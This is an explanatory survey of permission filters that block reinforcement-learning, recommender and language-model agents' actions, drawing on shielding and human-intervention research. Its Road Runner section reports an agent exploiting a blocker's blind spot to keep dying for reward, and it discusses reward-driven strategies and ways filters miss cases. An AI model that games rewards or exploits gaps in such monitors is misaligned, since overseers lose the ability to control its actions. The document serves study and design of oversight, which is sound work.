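# Learned permission filters: using human judgements of allowed actions to check reinforcement learning and recommendation agents before they act

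## What a permission filter is and where it sits

A permission filter is a software component that sits between an automated agent and the world the agent acts on. When the agent chooses an action, the filter checks it against human judgements about what is acceptable in that kind of situation, and allows or refuses it before it takes effect. If the filter refuses the action, it substitutes another or passes the decision to a person. The agent may be a program that learns a game by trial and error, a service that recommends films, or a language model that operates other software. In each case the filter takes the same two inputs, the situation and the proposed action.

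A separate component is useful because agents that learn from reward pursue whatever the reward measures, and people often care about things it leaves out. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, describe a parent who does not want a recommender to offer certain films to a child, however well those films would score, and a doctor who rules out a usually effective drug because of concern for the patient's quality of life. If the reward measures only ratings or recovery, it reflects neither objection, and the agent will not learn them from more training on the same reward.

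### The agent's loop

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent observes its situation, and its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions (or to probabilities over actions), selects an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new situation and a number, the reward. The agent then adjusts its policy to increase total reward, and the cycle repeats.

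The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Because P depends on a, each action affects which state the agent faces next.

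A contextual bandit is a simpler model that is common in recommendation. In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a user's profile, picks one option, and observes the reward of that option only. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) assumes that each context comes from a fixed distribution, so a choice does not affect later contexts. Its example is online advertising, where the context is the user's browsing history or location, the action is an advertisement, and the reward is a click or the revenue. *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (2026) uses the same model to choose exercises for learners, with the learner's gain in the relevant skill as the reward.

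Below, s stands for the situation in both models, whether it is the state of a robot's surroundings or the profile of a viewer.

### The permission function

A permission filter makes its judgements with a permission function, f(s, a), which takes a situation s and a proposed action a and returns 1 for "permit" or 0 for "refuse". Some designs add a third verdict, "ask", which sends the case to a person. The filter applies this function after the agent chooses an action and before the agent carries it out.

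*Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) distinguishes two forms of permissibility function: f₁(s, a, s′), which can be evaluated only after the agent has reached the next state s′, and f₂(s, a), which can be evaluated without performing the action. If the goal is only to save learning time, f₁ is useful enough, because one wasted move helps the learner avoid wasting more. For safety, f₁ comes too late, so a permission function has to have the form f₂. If s′ is a robot at the bottom of a staircase, for example, the robot has already fallen by the time f₁ can be evaluated.

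f₁ could still be used if a model predicted s′ and f₁ judged the prediction. Many earlier methods do something close to this, defining a set of safe states and checking whether the action leads out of it. Politowicz and colleagues object that this check requires the true transition function or an accurate model of it, and that neither is often available in practice. They argue that f₂ replaces the prediction with a simple lookup of the action. They are right about the computation, but a person still has to make the prediction. Someone who marks "turn right here" as forbidden has already worked out where turning right leads, so a permission function learned from such marks is limited by how well the people who made them foresaw the consequences.

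*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid in which some cells are pits of lava. The reward is +1 for the goal cell, −200 for lava and 0 for every other cell. In cell 34 (column 3, row 4), the agent proposes to move down to cell 33, which is harmless, so f(34, down) = 1. In cell 33 it proposes to move right, into the lava at cell 43, so f(33, right) = 0 and the agent stays where it is. Moving right is acceptable in most of the grid, so the value of f depends on the situation as well as the action.

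For the film recommender, s is the account and a is the film. Balakrishnan and colleagues imagine a parent who sets up an account for a child and gives examples of films the child may and may not watch. If the recommender proposes a violent thriller because viewers with similar histories rated it highly, f(s, a) is 0 on the child's account and 1 on the parent's own. A person could write down the verdict for every (s, a) pair in a small grid, but not for a film catalogue that grows each week. The function therefore has to extend a few dozen judgements to films the parent has never seen, which is where most of the difficulty with learned filters starts.

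### Before the choice or after it

The function can go in two places in the loop, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls preemptive and post-posed. The paper describes both for shields, which classify actions using a formal safety requirement and a model of the environment, but the placements work equally well for a function learned from human labels.

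In the preemptive arrangement, the permission function judges every available action before the agent chooses. The agent then receives a list of the actions with the verdict 1 and picks one, which the environment executes. The robot in cell 33 gets a list without the move "right", and the recommender gets a catalogue without the thriller. The agent must be able to accept a list that changes from step to step. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, several widely used learning algorithms have "masked" versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and without such a version this arrangement can be hard to build in. The arrangement also needs a set of actions small enough to check in advance, such as four compass moves, and so can't cover every sentence a language model might send.

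In the post-posed arrangement, the agent first chooses a proposed action from all those available. The permission function then assigns a 1 or a 0 to that single state-action pair. On a 1, the filter forwards the action unchanged; on a 0, it selects a different one. The action sent to the environment is called the executed action, and for a well-behaved agent it is the same as the proposed action in most steps. This is the placement that the name "permission filter" fits. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, it works even when the agent has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent doesn't need to be told that a shield is there. The review lists two drawbacks of overwriting an agent's choices, which are that it can slow exploration and can make the connection the agent learns between actions and rewards less clear.

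Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest a refinement that reduces the difference between the placements. The agent submits a ranking of actions, and the filter executes the first one that passes. If the agent ranks all its options by score, the result is the same as removing the forbidden options beforehand. In both cases, the highest-scoring permitted film appears on the screen. The placements can give different results when the agent proposes only one action, because the filter must then find a substitute without knowing the agent's second choice, or when the agent keeps learning from what happens to its proposals.

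### Independence from the agent

The filter is independent of the agent because the function f(s, a) does not use the agent's network weights, its estimates of future reward or its stated reasons. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) note in *Trial without Error* that their filter works with very different learning algorithms, and that researchers can try a new one without labelling more actions.

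This independence also has drawbacks. Abel and colleagues, who treat both the agent and the environment as black boxes, concede that an agent not built for the scheme cannot ask its human teacher informative questions. The teacher also cannot tailor advice to what the agent already knows or how it explores.

A filter's independence from the agent does not guarantee equal accuracy on every agent. Let f\* be the verdicts that the responsible person would give on reflection, and f the learned function. The error rate behind an agent with policy π is the probability that f(s, a) ≠ f\*(s, a) when the pairs (s, a) are those that π produces. Replacing the agent leaves f unchanged but changes the pairs, and the error rate changes with them. Suppose a film filter is right about everything except cartoons made for adults, which it mistakes for children's films. It will look nearly faultless behind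 a recommender that seldom proposes cartoons, but will fail every week behind one that proposes them often because they are popular with children. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a classifier trained on one agent's actions meets a different distribution of cases when it oversees another. Their filter did carry over to several other agents without a miss in one simple game, but this is evidence about only one easy rule.

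### False permits and false refusals

A filter can be wrong about an action in two ways. A false permit lets a forbidden action through (f(s, a) = 1 although f\*(s, a) = 0). A false refusal stops an allowed action (f(s, a) = 0 although f\*(s, a) = 1). In the technical literature, the meanings of "positive" and "negative" depend on what the classifier detects. Saunders and colleagues use a classifier that detects catastrophes, so their "false negative" is a false permit. Abel and colleagues also reverse the numbers, using 1 for an action that the filter should remove.

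A filter can avoid all false permits by refusing every action, or all false refusals by permitting every action, but either filter would be useless. In the literature on shields, a shield must satisfy both correctness (no unsafe action gets through) and minimal interference (the shield steps in as little as possible).

How many false refusals a filter makes depends on how permission is defined. The permissibility framework began as a way to speed up learning, and in it an action is non-permissible if it can never lead to an optimal solution. Politowicz and colleagues add unsafe actions to this set and block all of it, but still claim minimal interference. That may be true by their own standard, but judged on safety alone, every harmless but inefficient action their filter blocks is a false refusal.

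### Why a penalty is not a filter

The obvious alternative to a filter is to leave the loop as it is and lower the reward for forbidden actions. In the notation of Kushwaha and colleagues, with a single cost function, the agent maximises r(s, a) − λc(s, a), where c(s, a) measures the unwanted behaviour and λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of it. The agent can still take any action, including the forbidden ones.

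A penalty deters the agent only if it exceeds the extra reward the agent expects from the forbidden action. Suppose the thriller has an expected reward of 0.9 on the child's account and the best permitted film has one of 0.6. With c = 1 and a penalty of 0.2, the thriller still scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6. Any penalty above 0.3 reverses the order, and a designer who knows the rewards can set one far above that. But the agent has to learn about the penalty, and an agent without prior knowledge learns by incurring it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. The agent also does not always keep avoiding an action after it has been penalized. In two of the Atari games that Saunders and colleagues used, the penalty exceeded everything the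 agent could otherwise earn, and the agent's rate of catastrophes still did not appear to be falling to zero.

If f is right about a forbidden action, the filter blocks it every time the agent attempts it, whatever the agent has learned or forgotten. This makes filters well suited to limits that must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware, and note that engineers often enforce such limits with external safety filters. Filters also combine well with penalties. Saunders and colleagues block the action and penalize the agent for proposing it.

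### Origins

Permission filters took their present form in 2017 and 2018, drawing on research into human intervention and formal research on shields. In 2017, Abel and colleagues proposed that a human intervene through a program placed between the agent and its environment, and Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to take over from the human. The formal research built on earlier shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in an August 2017 preprint, published at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence as Alshiekh et al. (2018). Researchers are still extending the formal work, including in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

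## Training a permission classifier on human interventions

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues ran the founding experiment for learned permission filters on three Atari games. They wanted a reinforcement learner to master a game without causing any catastrophes, even at the start of training, when it acts almost at random. A person can prevent catastrophes by watching every action, but such an agent may need 100 million steps to learn, which is too many for anyone to watch. So a person watched for a few hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and the researchers trained a classifier to make the same decisions for the rest of the run. They called the scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL) and the classifier a Blocker.

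The overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe. An action is catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner. The overseer should let a learning car drive slowly, which is merely bad driving, but stop it from hitting a pedestrian. The overseer should block only catastrophes, because a classifier trained on blocks of merely bad actions will refuse harmless ones, and the agent needs to make harmless mistakes to learn.

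### From oversight to a classifier

During the oversight phase, which lasted about 4.5 hours, a new agent played the game at reduced speed. Two of the paper's authors acted as overseers. At each step, the overseer saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. The game executed acceptable actions. If an action was catastrophic, the overseer blocked it, sent a safe action to the game instead, and gave the agent a penalty in place of its reward. For each step, the software stored the situation s, the proposed action a, and whether the overseer had blocked it.

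The overseer therefore labelled every action, usually by doing nothing. This was convenient, but if the overseer missed a catastrophic action, the software stored it as acceptable.

The researchers then paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, to predict the stored decisions. The network took a colour image of the screen, 105 by 80 pixels, together with the proposed action, and produced a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that the overseer would probably block. The networks were small even for 2017. The one for Pong had two convolutional layers with four filters each, and the ones for Space Invaders and Road Runner had four layers with sixteen filters each. The agents worked from smaller greyscale images, so the classifier had more visual detail than the agent it was checking. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the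 researchers also gave blocked and permitted examples equal total weight in training. Blocked actions are rare, so without this step a network can achieve a low average error by permitting nearly everything.

In the last phase, the classifier replaced the person and the game ran at its usual speed for 12 to 24 hours. The classifier stays in place permanently because the agent still occasionally proposes forbidden actions after it has mastered the game.

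### Choosing the threshold

A threshold turns the classifier's score into a decision. Let p(s, a) be the score and θ the threshold. The permission function is f(s, a) = 0 (refuse) if p(s, a) > θ, and 1 (permit) otherwise. A lower θ means more refusals, with fewer false permits but more false refusals. A threshold of 0.5 would treat the two errors as equally bad, which makes little sense if a false permit causes a catastrophe and a false refusal only wastes a move.

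Saunders and colleagues wanted no false permits, so they recommend setting the threshold very low at first, where the filter refuses many harmless actions, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. This gives roughly the strictest filter that still lets the agent learn. If the threshold is too low, the agent fails to learn and the researchers lose some computing time, but if they had started high and worked down, they would have discovered each mistake through a catastrophe.

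This method can rule out false permits only on the examples the researchers have. An action unlike anything in the training set may get a score near zero, and then no usable threshold will block it.

A threshold also lets one classifier serve users who tolerate different amounts of risk. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, built a filter for language models that operate office software, with three verdicts: execute, ask and refuse. If "refuse" is the most probable verdict, the filter refuses, whatever the threshold τ. Otherwise it computes q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask)), executes the action if q is at least τ, and asks the user if not. With the same trained network, the τ that minimised the sum of unnecessary and missing questions was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The operator has to set τ by hand, which Chen and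 colleagues concede may take some trial and error in a new setting.

### Results in the three games

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophic. A3C and Double DQN, in the table below, are two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. A3C adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, while Double DQN estimates how much reward each action will bring.

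| Game | Algorithm | Declared catastrophe | Result behind the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | The agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | A3C | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

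Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the agent died about once every 200 frames without the filter and about once every 10,000 frames with it, a fiftyfold reduction that still fell short of the goal.

The agents that received only the penalty, without blocking, never stopped causing catastrophes, though they caused far fewer than agents with no oversight. The penalty exceeded the best total return by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. In Space Invaders, the algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1, which made such a penalty impossible. The filtered agents learned faster than those with the penalty alone and reached higher scores. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, which they had thought possible because replacing some of an agent's moves in effect changes the rules of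 the game.

These conditions favoured a filter because all the catastrophes were "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action at the last moment would avert them. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. The mistake that loses a point, by contrast, often comes hundreds of frames before the loss, so a filter that judged only the final move could not prevent it. With catastrophes of this kind, the overseers needed no skill at the games. They only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and know one action that avoided it.

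The agents also happened not to need the forbidden actions. In Space Invaders, for example, the filter would prevent a player from shooting a slit through the barrier and attacking from behind it. The agent did not appear to use that strategy, so the rule did not lower its score, though it might have lowered a stronger player's.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the classifier

The Road Runner figure in the table comes from a corrected classifier. The failure of an earlier version is probably the most instructive result in the paper.

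In this game the player runs from a coyote and collects points along the way. Dying at a particular moment makes the game repeat part of Level 1. Reinforcement learners often learn to do this on purpose, because they earn more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. A human player would not get stuck in this habit, but it is a good strategy for an agent guided only by the score. A filter that prevents every death on Level 1 removes this strategy.

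At first, the death rate with the classifier was very low. It began to rise after 16 million frames and eventually came close to the rate with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the classifier misjudged this because that part of the screen looks different from the rest. Earlier versions of the classifier had failed on other unusual cases in preliminary runs.

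The agent explored at random and repeated whatever brought reward, with no information about the classifier and no goal of defeating it. This is enough to find the classifier's errors, and Saunders and colleagues describe it as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs on which a classifier goes wrong. In the failed run, the death rate jumped a few times before the 16-million-frame mark and then fell again, and the agent's reward was low during these jumps. The classifier had made false permits then too, but the agent stopped exploiting them because dying in those ways brought little reward, and it kept exploiting only the one that brought more.

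The timing also shows how little the overseers could have seen in advance. This classifier's training set had 20,000 frames, and the agent found the corner after about 800 times as many.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the classifier. Average deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 20. They spent an average of 0.06 seconds per frame, too little time to have looked at each one again. Their appendix describes two faster methods, reviewing whole episodes and picking out frames where the classifier disagreed with its training label. Such a disagreement usually means that the classifier has learned the opposite from many similar frames, so the label may well be wrong.

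The reported repair consisted of better labels, without new examples from the strange corner, so some of the failure came from careless labelling rather than from the corner itself. A few missed blocks can do a lot of damage when catastrophes are rare, because each one removes an example of what to refuse and adds a false example of what to permit.

### The same classifier behind other agents

The Pong classifier learned from decisions about one A3C agent. Saunders and colleagues then used it, without further labelling, to filter the actions of A3C agents with different network designs and settings, a Double DQN agent, and an agent they had deliberately trained on a modified version of Pong that gave points for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

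The spoiled agent is the hardest of these tests because it starts with a strong tendency to do exactly what the filter forbids. Even so, this test is easier than Road Runner. In Pong, the correct verdict depends on the height of the paddle and whether the next move is downwards. The paddle can only approach the zone from above, so even an agent strongly inclined to enter it has no unusual route to find. Road Runner has many places and ways to die, and Saunders and colleagues report the transfer test only for Pong.

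### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time their method needs. Let t be the average time a person takes to judge one observation, and M the number of observations in the training set. The total time is

C = t × M.

Most of these observations are harmless. Let N be the number of catastrophes among them, and let ρ = M / N, the number of observations that the person has to watch for each catastrophe. Then M = ρ × N, and

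C = t × ρ × N.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, for roughly 20,000 observations.

The formula is useful because its three factors behave differently. t can't fall much below 0.1 seconds, because people can't judge an observation much faster than that. N depends on how complicated the forbidden class is, and 120 examples were enough for a strip at the bottom of the screen. ρ depends on the agent and can grow very large. The Pong agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone at first, but after about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to around 100,000.

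Suppose the researchers had started with an agent already trained in a similar game to avoid the zone. The person would then have to watch for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or most of a year in eight-hour shifts. The rule, the 120 examples the classifier needs and the time per judgement are all unchanged, but a safer agent supplies the examples more slowly, and the person spends the time in between confirming that harmless actions are harmless. Skipping the filter because the agent seems safe may not be justified, since the researchers may want the filter because they doubt that good habits from the old game will carry over to the new one.

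HIRL partly causes this problem, because its penalty teaches the agent to avoid the cases that the classifier needs. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples from the whole screen would take 70 hours of labelling. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre and some on the right. This solution works in a game that researchers can start from any position, but it has no obvious equivalent for a delivery robot on a public street.

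The estimates for harder games are discouraging. Montezuma's Revenge has many rooms with ledges, and if falling off any of them counts as a catastrophe, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. The paper estimates that the oversight would take a year or more. Overseeing that many frames around the clock would take 116 days at the minimum of 0.1 seconds per frame, and about two and a half years at Pong's 0.8 seconds.

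Training a classifier takes much less human time than watching the agent throughout training. In a 2018 conference abstract, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that watching all 5 million training frames would have taken 125 hours. The second figure looks like a slip. Five million frames is 125 times 40,000, so at the same speed the work would take 500 hours.

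Their suggestions for reducing the human labour each act on one of the factors. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N, and an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, for instance in a simulation, lowers ρ. Agents that learn faster can help or hurt, because they reach the dangerous parts of the game sooner but also learn sooner to avoid them. The software could also call the person only when it needs a judgement. But whatever decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it must be as reliable as the filter it is supposed to help train.

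### Asking about fewer cases

In active learning, the system chooses which cases a person should label. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes an agent that finishes an episode, computes how uncertain it is about each action it took, and requests feedback on only the most uncertain ones. Several trainers answer, and the method weights their answers by its estimate of each trainer's reliability. Agents learned faster this way in most of the tests, which included small games and a simulator of blood glucose control in diabetes. However, the trainers were simulated, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The method is also hard to apply to a permission filter, because trainers give feedback after the episode, when any catastrophe has already happened, and they judge whether an action was the best one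 available, not whether it was allowed.

*General Hazard Detection* (2026) applies active learning to a hazard detector. People label the cases on which the model is unsure. Where the model is confident and its predictions are consistent, the method also uses the model's own answers as labels. This reduces the number of human labels, but the Road Runner corner is a reason for caution about self-labelling. If a classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of case, nobody checks those cases, and the method adds the wrong answers to the training set as correct labels.

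A filter can also refer cases to people while it is in use. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tests a language model that checks a research assistant's plans, sources and reports, and calls a person when its confidence is low. On 828 test examples, it called a person 45 to 94 times (about 5.4% to 11.4%), depending on the underlying model. Reviewers took about 53 seconds to assess a source and 57 to assess a report, so each test run took them at most an hour and a half. These judgements are far slower than judgements about Pong. If a filter for such an assistant needed as many human labels as the Pong classifier, about 20,000, labelling would take nearly 300 hours.

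In each run, the reviewers disagreed with the model only once or twice. The paper concludes that the model is typically right even when it is unsure. That is a fair reading of the unsure cases, but the reviewers never see the model's confident mistakes, so the count doesn't include them.

Using one person's decisions to predict another's can also reduce the number of human judgements needed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant may share in various situations, such as booking a flight. Their model predicts a user's decisions from the user's own past answers and from those of people who answered similarly. With no history for the user, it is right 66.9% of the time, and a history of one to four past queries improves this by 10.8%. Overall accuracy is 85.1%. A stricter confidence cut-off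 raises it to 94.4%, but the model then gives no verdict on some requests. A few answers per user evidently help a lot, but a filter that wrongly predicts about one decision in seven falls far short of the standard that the Atari researchers set themselves.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a person to rank several items or pick out an exemplar, instead of answering yes or no for each item. The algorithm chooses the question expected to yield the most information per second of the person's time. In a task of classifying words by sentiment, this cut learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning that used labels alone. The approach should suit prohibitions that come in degrees. A parent who ranks five films by suitability makes ten pairwise comparisons at once, although the ranking alone does not determine which films are permitted. Ranking would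 add little for a yes-or-no prohibition, such as keeping a paddle out of a forbidden zone.

### Labels from people who stop or take over a robot

Robotics researchers have returned to the original idea of treating an intervention as a label. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a model to detect failures using a robot control station's records of when an operator takes over and hands back control. These labels require no extra annotation, but they arrive late because the operator reacts some time after the action that caused the problem. The method therefore moves the start of each failure 1.5 seconds earlier and ignores the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, when it is unclear whether the failure had already begun. Even with these adjustments, *ValueFormer* draws only 20% of its training frames from takeovers, because these labels are noisier than manual ones.

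Saunders and colleagues avoided the delay in human reactions by slowing the game down until the person could react to each proposed action, but a robot arm can't always be slowed down this way. Labels from ordinary takeovers show only that trouble began somewhere in a window of a few seconds, while a permission function has to judge a single action.

Other methods require less work from the person. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the person only stops a run when it becomes unsafe and doesn't have to steer the robot back. In *TraCeS* (2025), people label whole runs, and the method infers which steps broke the constraint. One label covers hundreds of steps, so people make far fewer judgements. But they give the label after the constraint has already been broken, so this method can train a filter in a simulator or from old records but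 can't keep the first run safe.

*UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model on past human interventions to decide when a learning robot needs help and to supply the correction. It reports higher success on manipulation tasks with substantially fewer human interventions. It argues that slow, unproductive exploration is the main problem in this type of training and catastrophic failure a smaller one, so the model steps in when the robot is making no progress. Most of the human work it saves is therefore coaching. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human takeover as a safety backstop, so a person still has to guard against disaster, which HIRL was meant to automate.

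### Labels that language models write and people check

For agents that use software, the most common way to save labour since 2025 has been to let language models write the labels. *WebGuard* (2025) still relies on human annotators, who assigned one of three risk levels to individual actions on 193 websites. Labelling by hand is slow, and several newer datasets use people only to check the labels.

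The amount of checking varies. In *DreamGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 proposes the first hazardous step in a record when the original dataset has no reliable label, and two people review the proposal independently. They mark the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard and don't count actions that merely look unsafe. In *StepSafe* (2026), a second model checks the proposed label. It receives the case and the label without the first model's reasoning, and is told to look for typical mistakes, such as treating an action as permitted just because the agent has a tool for it.

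*PlanGuard* (2026) measures how accurate such labels are. Three language models judge whether a robot's plan is safe, and the majority decides. Three experts then labelled a random 1% of the data without seeing the models' verdicts. The models' majority vote matched the experts' labels in 96.0% of cases. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 95.65%, compared with 90% to 92% for the individual models. *PlanGuard* concludes that the vote is a reliable substitute for full manual labelling, which seems reasonable for a training set. But a random check estimates how many labels are wrong without finding most of them. A classifier may average out the wrong labels if they are scattered, but if they are concentrated in one type of plan, it will learn the error as if it were a rule. Checking for such a concentration is worth some effort, since a short search for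 wrong labels in Road Runner cut deaths by a factor of 20.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, an October 2026 study of content moderation, reports that model-written labels reduced human labour by 27%, 52% and 85% on three types of issue. A label from a locally run model cost 6.8% as much as a human one, and total labelling costs fell by 25% to 79%. This wide range suggests that an average saving would be a poor guide for a new category.

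Chen and colleagues give the fullest account of this approach for a permission filter. They installed nine real applications on their own machines, including email, team chat, health records and a password manager, and filled them with invented data. A language model then used the applications to carry out tasks with no safety checks. Two other language models independently judged each action from what was known before it ran, using a list of fourteen patterns. For example, a pure search counts as "execute", a payment with no amount as "ask", and the export of access tokens as "refuse". The researchers settled the two models' disagreements and audited the entire test set, where they report 92% human agreement.

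This setup reduces ρ as well as t. The task-writing model was told to write workflows that move from routine steps to dangerous ones, and 27.7% of actions in the test set should be refused. That is one in every 3.6 observations, compared with one in 166 in Pong. Because the data was invented, nobody had to wait for an agent to misbehave, and no one was harmed. However, the mix of cases comes from the scripts, and a deployed agent will produce a different one.

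The filter is a small model trained on 7,767 of these records. Training raised its accuracy on the test set from 52.0% to 91.0%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, reached 72.7%. The general models had no training on these labels, so part of the gap may come from the filter having been trained on this particular list of patterns. On the email application, which the researchers kept out of training, the filter scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%. The filter refused 92.7% of the test actions that called for refusal. For the rest, it either asked the user or allowed the action.

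## Explicit permission rules, written by hand or learned from judged cases

A permission rule is a condition that a person can read, such as "do not steer right when the car is near the right edge of the road". A permission classifier instead produces a score, and a reader cannot tell from its weights why it refused one action and allowed another. If people can write enough rules in advance, a filter can check proposed actions against them without any labelled examples. Otherwise, people can judge individual cases, and the rules can be learned from those judgements.

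### Rules for three simulated tasks

Politowicz and colleagues write their rules by hand. They start from the set of actions that a filter should block in a state s:

A_unp(s) = A_unsafe(s) ∪ A_np(s)

A_unsafe(s) contains the actions that are unsafe in state s, and A_np(s) contains those that can never lead to an optimal solution. The designer describes the state by a few measurable features, such as an angle or a position, looks at the range of each, and writes down the values for which a particular action belongs in the set. An action counts as permissible unless it is known to be non-permissible, so any action the designer leaves out is allowed.

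Their simplest task is CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. An episode lasts up to 200 steps. It ends early if the pole tips by 12 degrees or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre of its track. If θ is the angle of the pole and θ̇ the speed at which the angle changes, the two rules are:

- do not push left if θ < −3° and θ̇ < 0
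- do not push right if θ > 3° and θ̇ > 0

If negative angles are leans to the left, the first rule forbids pushing the cart left when the pole leans more than 3 degrees left and is still falling left. But that push would help keep the pole up, just as someone balancing a broom on one palm moves the hand towards the side the broom is falling to. The paper's text defines the unsafe behaviour as the opposite, moving the cart away from the direction of tipping. It doesn't say which direction is negative, so either negative angles are leans to the right or the printed formula has the two pushes swapped. The agent learned quickly with the filter in place, so the program itself was probably correct.

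Politowicz and colleagues compared their filter with the same learning algorithm on its own and with two other shields. The first, a pre-computed shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues introduced, works out a set of safe states in advance from a formal safety requirement. The second uses a model to simulate what would follow an action and rejects the action if every simulated future ends in an unsafe state. The other two tasks were Lane Keeping, in which the agent steers a simulated car, and FlappyBird, in which it flies a bird through gaps between pipes. In the table, δ is the car's position across the road, from −1 at the right edge to 1 at the left.

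| Task | Forbidden by the rules | Learner behind the rules | Learner alone | Pre-computed shield | Simulating shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | The two pushes above | Optimal after 200 episodes | Not yet optimal after 500 | Better at first, then worse | Slower, and worse in the end |
| Lane Keeping | Steering right if δ < −0.5, left if δ > 0.5 | Solved after 40 episodes | Had trouble reaching a solution | Competitive, but a lower best score | Much worse |
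| FlappyBird | Not flapping below the gap, flapping above it | Average reward of 200 after 1,550 episodes | The same after 1,750 | Never solved the task | Fastest at first, but a lower best score |

Each result comes from five runs. The difference in FlappyBird looks small, but those 200 episodes took more than 20 hours of computing.

The comparison is good evidence that a few simple rules can speed up learning, but weaker evidence about which kind of shield is best. The pre-computed shield credited rewards to the action the agent proposed, even when the shield had replaced that action, and Politowicz and colleagues attribute some of its poor results to this. In Lane Keeping, this shield also needed a simplified task with five steering positions. Both rival shields used the same incomplete definition of safety, and this suits a method that relies on the agent to learn the rest.

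The evidence about safety is weaker. The paper shows a test run of each method's best policy, and the agents constrained by the rules take no forbidden actions in these runs. Any working filter would produce this result, because it blocks those actions. The number of fallen poles and crashed cars during training would be a better measure of safety.

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) also used rules for both protection and training. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, they placed rule-based "safety cages" over a reinforcement learner that controlled a car's motion along its lane. The cages made the vehicle safer and gave the learner a weak training signal, which helped it converge.

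### What the guarantee covers

Politowicz and colleagues claim that their filter satisfies guaranteed correctness, meaning that the agent always meets the user's safety specification. They argue from the assumption that every unsafe action ends the episode with the lowest possible reward. Such an action cannot be part of an optimal solution, so it is non-permissible, and A_unsafe(s) lies inside A_unp(s). The filter blocks every action in A_unp(s), and therefore every unsafe action.

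The last step is the weak one, because a program can block only the actions that someone has listed. Let L(s) be the actions that the written rules forbid in state s. The conclusion holds only if L(s) contains every action in A_unsafe(s). An assumption about rewards cannot ensure this, because it concerns the environment and not the list. Politowicz and colleagues also present it as an advantage of the method that the designer does not have to specify the set for every state. They deliberately made the 3-degree limit in CartPole incomplete.

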